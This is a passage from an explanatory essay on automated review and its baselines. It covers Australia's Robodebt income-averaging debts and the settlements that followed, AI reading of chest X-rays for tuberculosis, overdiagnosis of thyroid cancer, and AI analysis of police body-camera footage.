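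The case-by-case comparison was wrong too. The old reviews produced few bad debts because officers checked the average against other evidence, and the department was about to remove that check but keep the averaging. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments.

The department went ahead with Robodebt even though its own comparison with human reviewers had exposed the problem with averaging. According to the Attorney-General's Department, an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence that human baselines fail to detect a bad method.

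Another internal document, from December 2014, recorded that averaging increased debts by about 13%. A budget planner might accept an error of that size in the total, but the figure doesn't show how many letters stated the wrong amount. Debts that are too low can partly offset debts that are too high, so nearly every letter could be wrong even if the error in the total is modest.

Officials in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, saw the problem early. One told the anti-corruption investigators that the proposal had seemed laughable, and another that it was bad enough to make them want to swear. Neither said so to the other department at the time. The Department of Social Services' own policy and legal advisers warned in late 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had corruptly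 misled colleagues about the proposal in 2015, and that another had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the software's rules and concluded that it raised accurate debts based on the information available. In the picker's case, that information was a correct annual total, which the software would have correctly divided by 26. Ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's report for the next two years as proof that the programme was lawful.

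### Method, volume and burden of proof

Robodebt combined an unlawful calculation with a huge increase in cases and a new rule about the burden of proof. One way to estimate how much each of these contributed is to imagine the programme without it.

If the department had used the same unlawful method but kept to 20,000 reviews a year, it would have reviewed about 87,000 files between July 2015 and November 2019. Even if every review had produced a wrong debt, that would have affected a fifth as many people as the 433,000 who were affected. The increase in volume therefore accounts for at least four-fifths of the people affected.

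But if the department had sent just as many letters and raised debts only when it had evidence of fortnightly earnings, none of those people would have had an averaged debt. By that reckoning, the method accounts for all of them. The two shares add up to more than 100% because the causes multiply each other, so there is no correct way to divide the blame between them. (In the rate and volume formula, the harm per case and the number of cases both rose.)

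The burden of proof is harder to separate from the volume of reviews, because shifting it to recipients made that volume manageable. Under the old system, an officer who couldn't settle a discrepancy with the recipient had to get more precise payment records from the employer. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. At 20,000 letters a week, a similar response rate would have left officers with about 12,000 unresolved cases every week, more than half of what they used to review in a year. The department avoided this work by treating a failure to respond as grounds for a debt.

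The software saved less labour than it appeared to, because recipients now had to do much of the work. If each spent five hours (an invented figure) looking for old payslips and bank statements, 20,000 letters a week would take up 100,000 hours, about what 2,600 full-time employees work in a week. These hours didn't appear in the department's budget. Recipients were also worse at the job than officers. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the legal power to demand the documents itself.

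Recipients had no such power, and some were looking for five-year-old records. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful, and some people didn't want a former boss to know that they had been on benefits. Others never saw the letter, because the department had sent it to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked.

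This shift could do harm even when the final calculation was lawful. Some people received a letter, found their old payslips and ended up with a debt based on their real earnings. The settlement approved in 2026 puts them in a category that receives nothing, because none of their debt was calculated by averaging. Some of them did owe money, but the royal commission questioned how many overpayments were large enough to justify interrupting someone's life years later. It also said nobody knew how many of the debts cost more to recover than they brought in.

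### What the volume did to complaints and appeals

The department designed the system so that people would respond online instead of contacting staff, and the expected savings depended on this. Employees left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters for that reason. But the website sometimes failed, people had trouble uploading documents, and nobody had tested the screens with users. So many people needed help that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency workers to handle enquiries, which is partly why it never came close to the promised savings.

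In Victoria Legal Aid's 2019 survey of its clients, described in the service's *Beyond robodebt*, 78% said they had trouble dealing with Centrelink, the department's welfare agency, about their debt. These clients had sought legal help, so the figure among all recipients may well have been lower.

Formal review was supposed to catch the remaining mistakes. In November 2014, the policy department had advised that it couldn't let any averaged debt reach a tribunal, and that officers would have to investigate fully whenever someone asked for a review. The plan could therefore save labour only if most people with wrong debts didn't object. If 5% of the people who received the 20,000 weekly letters had asked for a review, the department would have had to do 52,000 full investigations a year, more than twice as many as before automation.

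Many people had little chance to object to their debts, since the notices didn't explain how the amounts were calculated. Legal aid commissions and community legal centres helped some of them. The department hadn't consulted any outside welfare organisations about the programme, so these services couldn't prepare for the extra clients. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government take the services' work into account when it next reviewed legal aid funding.

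Debt collection sometimes continued even during an appeal. A Senate committee report quoted by barnoldlaw (2022) describes a woman with a brain injury whose debt a tribunal was reviewing. The agency confirmed that her record contained an instruction to pause recovery, but a collection team kept phoning her to demand payment. When her adviser complained, the agency first suggested that the calls were probably a scam.

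People who reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often had a good case. Several members set debts aside because averaging alone couldn't prove an overpayment. The department complied in each appellant's case but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so the next recipient's lawyer might never learn of them.

Under the old system, officers decided each debt individually, so correcting debts one at a time was a reasonable remedy. When software applies the same faulty rule to hundreds of thousands of people, a successful appeal corrects one debt but leaves the rule in place. The department could also use individual corrections to try to avoid a ruling on its method. When Masterton, a recipient, challenged averaging in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending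 the case. A second case, Amato, led to a settlement in which the court declared that averaged income couldn't establish a debt.

The commission recommended, among other things, publishing the tribunal's first-level welfare decisions and barring the agency from collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows it. It also suggested creating a body to audit automated decisions, which could find a faulty rule without waiting for an affected person to appeal. Services Australia, as the department is now called, reports that the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

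### The settlements

A class action, in which many people sue together, was better suited to the scale of the problem. Recipients started one in November 2019 and settled it for $112 million, which the court approved in June 2021. This money was in addition to the refunds, and Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that it was interest and included legal costs.

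The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class appealed in 2024, arguing that officials had known the programme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Legal costs of up to $13.5 million and administration costs of up to $60 million could bring the total to $548.5 million.

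The government has therefore repaid the money it collected through averaging and may spend another $660.5 million on the two settlements. This isn't the final balance for the whole programme, because the government kept money from debts it could prove in other ways. But on the averaged debts alone, it would have been far better off not examining the records at all.

Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. People who had repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss, unless the department properly recalculated the debt and found they owed at least as much. Those who choose an individual assessment can claim more, including up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Some close relatives and partners of people who died can also claim, if the debt materially contributed to the death and the bereavement caused them a psychiatric illness.

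Individual assessments again require someone to read each person's evidence. The law firm running the scheme expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

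## Medical scans and police video that no one would have reviewed

Most of the people caught up in Robodebt would have been better off if the government had never examined their records, but going unexamined can be fatal for someone with undetected tuberculosis (TB). TB is a bacterial disease that usually attacks the lungs and spreads through the air. It often kills people who go untreated, but antibiotics cure most people who get treatment. Chest X-rays often show signs of TB, and portable machines can now take them almost anywhere, but many places with a lot of TB have no radiologist to read them.

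### Reading X-rays without a radiologist

Computer-aided detection software can read the X-ray instead. It checks the image for features that suggest TB and gives it a score, which runs from 0 to 1 in the program qXR. Because the score is not a diagnosis, the screening programme chooses a threshold and asks people who score above it for sputum, which a laboratory tests for the bacteria.

A lower threshold finds more cases but sends more healthy people for the test. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review from April 2026, therefore treats the threshold as a choice for each programme. It depends on how common TB is locally, what the programme is trying to achieve and how many tests its laboratories can do. For 10,000 people, 100 of whom have TB, the options might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

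| Threshold | Sputum tests | TB cases found | TB cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 65 | 35 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 85 | 15 |
| Low | 2,000 | 95 | 5 |

Going from the high threshold to the medium one costs 35 extra tests for each extra case. Going from medium to low costs 100.

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) conditionally recommended that programmes may use software for the computer-aided detection of tuberculosis (TB) "in place of human readers" to screen people aged 15 and over. It rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in a later guideline. In June 2025 WHO approved six products that had met its standards in an independent assessment, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO doesn't yet recommend the software for children under 15, and people who screen positive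 should have a confirmatory test before they start treatment.

WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that the 2021 recommendation drew on three evaluations that compared the software's accuracy with that of human readers. Such comparisons can show whether the software is a safe substitute for a reader, but not how much a clinic that never had a reader would gain from using it.

Suppose a radiologist would find 92 of the 100 cases by ordering 1,000 tests, the same number that result from using the software at the medium threshold. The software finds 85, so it is worse than the radiologist by seven cases. But if the nearest radiologist is a day's travel away and fully booked, those seven people go undiagnosed with or without the software, and it still finds 85 people whose X-rays nobody would have read.

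The real gain is fewer than 85 cases, because the alternative to the software is rarely nothing. A nurse can ask people whether they have been coughing for weeks, and WHO accepts such questions as a way to screen. If the questions alone would have found 40 of the 85, the software adds 45. Some of those 45 people would have gone to a hospital once they were ill enough, perhaps after infecting their families. The software could still save many lives, but an evaluator who credited it with all 85 cases would overstate its benefit.

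### What field studies have found

Researchers struggle to measure how many cases the software misses, because most programmes test only people with high scores. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* reports on a screening programme in Uganda that reduced this problem by setting its threshold for testing at just 0.1. Between June 2022 and March 2024, the programme offered X-rays to people aged 15 and over, whether or not they had symptoms. The researchers wanted to know whether different thresholds for different ages and sexes would work better than a single one. An older person's lungs, for example, may have scars that raise the score. The programme didn't ask people who scored below 0.1 for a sample, so any figure for missed cases still depends on assumptions about that group.

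In *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) developed a practical way for a project in Manila to calibrate its own threshold, partly by analysing earlier data. They also studied whether the method was feasible and acceptable in a district with a lot of TB.

*AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* describes a study in Yichang, central China, in which researchers ran software over existing X-rays of 93,319 patients from 39 county and township health facilities. Laboratory tests had confirmed TB in 273 of the patients. The software flagged 229 of those 273 (84%), while radiologists had flagged only 70 (26%) in their original reports.

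In Yichang, the software did far better than the human readers who were available. But all 273 patients were eventually diagnosed, so the software could at most have diagnosed them sooner. The count excludes patients whose TB was never confirmed, and because the study was retrospective, no doctor acted on the software's results.

Only 0.3% of the patients had confirmed TB, so false alarms could easily outnumber correct flags. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of the others (an invented rate), it would raise about 4,650 false alarms and have a precision of about 5%. That is hardly better than the 4% of the invented fraud agency that searched a million unselected files. But patients wrongly flagged for TB give a sputum sample and worry until the result comes back, and those correctly flagged get a cure instead of a penalty.

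### Correct findings that harm the patient

A second test can clear up a false alarm, but it doesn't help when the first test correctly found a disease that would never have harmed the patient. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. ecancer's *Overdiagnosis is a major driver of the thyroid cancer epidemic* uses the term for finding a tumour that would almost certainly never have made the patient ill or shortened their life.

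In 2011, doctors in South Korea diagnosed thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate, yet the death rate from the disease had remained stable. Ahn, Kim and Welch, who published these figures in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, attributed this pattern to widespread screening. If the additional tumours had been dangerous, deaths should have risen too, unless treatment had improved just enough to offset the increase. Kang et al. (2020) report that diagnoses peaked in 2012 at 12 times the 1999 rate and had dropped to 7 times the 1999 rate by 2015. A cancer is unlikely to become 40% rarer in three years, so doctors were probably looking for it less.

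South Korea was an extreme case of a wider pattern. According to ecancer, the International Agency for Research on Cancer studied 12 countries and estimated that 50% to 90% of thyroid cancers in women in high-income countries were overdiagnosed.

The Korean tumours were cancers, so each one would have counted as a correct detection in a test of accuracy. But a patient whose whole thyroid is removed has to take hormone tablets for life, and gets no benefit from the surgery if the tumour was harmless. An AI system as good as the best ultrasound specialist would have produced the same epidemic of diagnoses at lower cost.

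AI could also look for disease in scans that hospitals already have. The Yichang researchers did something similar when they searched old X-rays for TB. A chest CT ordered to check for pneumonia, for example, also shows parts of the heart, the spine and often the thyroid. Thyroid screening at least required healthy people to come in for an ultrasound, whereas software can search a hospital's archive without the patients knowing.

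The value of such a search depends largely on the disease. TB is dangerous, infectious and curable, so finding it early helps both the patient and other people. A small thyroid tumour is not infectious and is usually not dangerous. A hospital that searched the same archive for both, with equally accurate software, could do a lot of good by looking for TB and mostly harm by looking for small thyroid tumours.

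### Why screening trials count deaths

Judged by survival rates, the Korean screening would have looked very successful. Suppose 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 50 are alive five years after diagnosis, a survival rate of 50%. If screening then finds the same 100 cancers and 900 harmless ones, 950 of the 1,000 patients survive for five years, or 95%, even though the same 50 people die.

Early diagnosis can distort survival statistics even if every tumour is dangerous. Suppose a patient will die at 70 whatever the doctors do. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 68, the patient survives for two years after diagnosis. If a scan finds the tumour at 62, the patient survives for eight years after diagnosis, but has spent six more years as a cancer patient without living any longer.

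Researchers avoid these errors by randomly offering screening to some people and leaving others to their usual care. They count deaths from the disease in each group, including deaths among people who declined the scan or whose tumours it missed. Finding harmless tumours can't make screening look better, because those tumours would not have killed anyone.

Deaths can take a decade or more to accumulate, so researchers sometimes count late-stage cancers as an earlier sign of success. If screening catches dangerous tumours in time, fewer people in the screened group should reach that stage. Researchers should count the cases rather than their share of all diagnoses, because detecting 900 harmless tumours would shrink the share without preventing any late-stage cancers.

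The unscreened group provides a no-analysis baseline, and the screened group has all the scans, biopsies and operations the programme generates. Comparing the two groups therefore includes the volume effect, which a test of accuracy on a fixed set of images misses. Uplift studies of AI also miss it, because the researchers set the task.

AI evaluators could borrow the design by randomising who gets analysed. The fraud agency could run its system on files from 50 of its 100 districts, chosen at random, and leave the other 50 unanalysed. After a year it would compare the two groups on the money lost to fraud, the number of honest people who lost payments and the hours staff and the public spent on disputes. High precision would matter in this comparison only if it improved those outcomes.

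The agency couldn't wait ten years for results, because it would have replaced the system several times by then. It would need measures that give results sooner, as the number of late-stage cancers does in screening trials. Comparing searched districts with the others would also miss any harm that spreads beyond the searched districts. If residents everywhere hear about the system and become afraid to claim benefits, fear will look equally common in both groups.

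### Software that reviews police video

Police departments have already run trials of this kind on their own officers. Many American officers wear body cameras, partly in the hope that they will behave better if someone might watch the recording, but usually nobody does. Officers in Spokane County, Washington, generate thousands of hours of video a month, most of which is never watched, according to R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026).

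One of the best-known review programs is Truleo, which transcribes the audio and analyses what people say. It alerts supervisors when officers swear, insult people or threaten them, according to Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023). ProPublica reports that the police in Paterson, New Jersey, also planned to use it to detect frisks, pursuits and uses of force. The software can also recognise good conduct. Michigan Public (2024) describes a traffic stop in Alameda, California, that it rated as highly professional, partly because the officer had quickly explained the reason for the stop.

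Truleo costs roughly $50 per officer per month, according to Popular Science's *Police are paying for AI to analyze body cam audio for ‘professionalism’*. If an officer records 60 hours a month (an invented figure), that is about 83 cents per hour of video, less than any department could pay a sergeant to watch it.

The images in police video are hard for AI models to analyse. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, published in September 2026, describes tests in which AI models failed in one of four cases to identify basic details, such as whether an officer had drawn a gun or handcuffed someone. Developers train these models on clear, well-lit, staged video, but a camera on a running officer's chest produces grainy, blurred footage.

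### Unreported stops in New York

In 2013, a federal court found that New York's police had been stopping and frisking people unconstitutionally, and it appointed a monitor to oversee reforms. Officers may question someone who is free to leave, but they need reasonable suspicion of a crime to detain anyone, and they must then file a report. A person detained without a report may have no way to show that it happened. In one study, over half of the unreported stops that retired judges found did not end in an arrest, which would have left other paperwork.

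New York City police officers recorded about 4.7 million videos of investigative encounters in 2023. The monitor's team audits about 575 encounters a quarter. In April 2026 the monitor, Mylan Denerstein, gave the court *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (Denerstein, 2026), in which a team affiliated with Stanford University tested whether software could help choose which encounters to audit.

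The researchers trained fairly simple models to recognise the words typical of a stop, using 2,858 encounters that the monitor's team or retired judges had already classified. One model distinguished stops from lesser encounters 82% of the time, on a test where guessing would score 50%. When the researchers used only encounters that officers had recorded as minor, the best model scored 73%.

A model that is wrong in more than a quarter of such cases can help decide which videos a lawyer watches, but it shouldn't decide whether an officer broke the law. The monitor's team had audited 1,156 recordings of supposedly minor encounters and found 216 unreported stops (18.7%). If they had watched only the 300 recordings that the 82% model ranked highest, they would have found half of these stops with about a quarter of the work.

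The study then extrapolates to the whole department, where officers make about 183,000 recordings of minor encounters a month. It suggests that almost all of the top-ranked 3%, or 5,490 recordings, would show unreported stops. That number is probably much too high, because it is based on only the seven top-ranked recordings, which all showed unreported stops. Those seven were 3% of the 216 unreported stops but only 0.6% of the 1,156 recordings, and 0.6% of 183,000 is about 1,100. That would still be a lot compared with the roughly 1,400 stops a month that officers reported in 2023, though several recordings may show the same stop.

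As in TB screening, if the monitor checked only the recordings with high scores, it couldn't measure how many cases the models miss. The models use transcripts, so they can't detect when several officers have silently surrounded someone. The researchers therefore want the monitor to keep auditing some recordings at random, which is also the only simple way to find out whether unreported stops are becoming rarer.

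Some of the worst problems seem to be in the unwatched recordings. In Vital City's *Use AI to analyze bodyworn camera footage*, members of the team report little or no racial disparity in how lawfully officers behaved during stops they had reported. In unreported stops, the model's estimated probability of unlawful behaviour was 16% to 26% higher for Black and Hispanic people. These are a model's estimates, not a judge's rulings, but they suggest that an audit of reported stops alone would have missed the disparity.

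A better search won't achieve much if nobody acts on what it finds. Denerstein notes that the department's own reviewers identified more than 4,000 improper stops, frisks or searches in 2024. Eight of these led to formal discipline by a supervisor, and another 110 led to a negative comment for an officer. A TB programme would likewise save few people if it treated such a small share of the patients it found.

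### Trials with police officers

*AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* describes a six-month trial in two Arizona police departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande. The researchers randomly chose which officers would have Truleo review their recordings. The reviewed officers earned more ratings of high professionalism, but the difference could have been due to chance. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. When the researchers pooled the two departments, the result depended on how they corrected for multiple comparisons.

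The professionalism ratings are a weak measure of whether Truleo works because Truleo produced them. An officer might learn to say the phrases it rates highly without treating people any better, much as a screening programme can diagnose more cancers without saving any lives. Use of force is a better measure because it matters to the public regardless of how the software rates the officer's language.

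*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two further randomised trials in large American police agencies and calls the results mixed but positive. In one agency, which was under a consent decree (a court-enforced reform agreement), officers had significantly fewer interactions that fell below professional standards. In the other, which had no outside oversight, highly professional interactions became more common. The evidence so far supports a modest improvement in how officers behave, which is still more than video can achieve when no one watches it. Comparing the software with a human reviewer would not have revealed this improvement.

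### The officers' objections

The head of Seattle's police union called using Truleo "spying" on officers. He has a point about the change in scale. Officers who agreed to wear cameras could reasonably expect a supervisor to watch a recording after a shooting or a complaint, but not that the supervisor would get an alert whenever an officer swore. Most employees would resent software checking every word they said at work, and officers might avoid frank conversations that help them do the job.

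Unlike most employees, however, police officers can detain people and use force against them, and the public pays for the cameras largely to keep a check on those powers. The department can meet much of the union's objection and keep the main benefit by reviewing only the officers' dealings with the public and discarding what they say among themselves.

Seattle stopped using the software in early 2023, and Vallejo, California, did so later that year. Open Vallejo's *Under union pressure, Vallejo police chief ends body camera analysis* (2023) reports that Truleo's co-founder told the outlet that no other departments had ever cancelled, and that these two had failed to sit down with their unions and explain the benefits. Seattle may have had another reason. In January 2023, a police camera recorded an officer mocking the death of a 23-year-old student whom another officer's car had struck.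 KUOW's *Seattle police ended body camera analysis* reports that, days later, a union official implicated in the scandal was involved in cancelling the contract.

### Searching the footage for something else

Body cameras also record victims, witnesses, children and people's homes. The American Civil Liberties Union's Washington branch objected to the Seattle programme because the footage contains so much about people not suspected of a crime, according to Axios' *Seattle police stop using AI system to analyze bodycam footage* (2023). Truleo says it can automatically remove information that identifies them. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo's software, recommends independent testing, democratic approval before a department adopts such a system, and continuing openness about how it works.

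Redaction protects bystanders only if the police want to use the footage solely to review officers, and newer products have wider uses. The federal government recently awarded Spokane County almost $1 million for a system that turns its video into a searchable index. A supervisor can type "step out of the vehicle" and go straight to an arrest. In *OmniEye*, Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues (2026) describe a system that analyses the pictures and sound in every 30 seconds of footage, stores the results in a database and lets officers query them. The researchers built it for training and review, but if it can find every time an officer shouted, it can probably also find everyone who mentioned a certain name.

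Some police forces are already using AI to look for suspects. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) reports that 12 agencies are testing software from the start-up Longeye that lets detectives search jail phone calls, interviews and police footage for evidence. Police in Edmonton, Canada, tested face recognition until the end of 2025, comparing faces in body-camera video with a list of about 7,000 people. Officers received no alerts during the trial, but the same cameras could send alerts in future.

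AI searches of police video can also help the accused. In Wisconsin, police gave the defence lawyer Jessa Nicholson Goetz 40 hours of video shortly before a sexual assault trial. Few defence lawyers have time to watch that much video for one client. An AI review helped uncover what the defence called bad faith by the police, and the defence asked the court to dismiss the case, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024).

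If a city left all its police footage unwatched, it would protect the privacy of a family whose kitchen appears in the background of a recording. It would also protect officers who detain people without reporting it, and leave those people without evidence. A no-analysis baseline has to include both effects. In TB screening, the people who risk an unnecessary test are largely the same people who may gain a cure. With police video, one person may lose privacy so that another can prove an unlawful stop. A city can reduce that loss by limiting routine searches to officers' conduct and requiring a judge's approval to search for anyone else. It should set these limits before buying the software, because once the footage is indexed, searching it for something else takes almost no effort.
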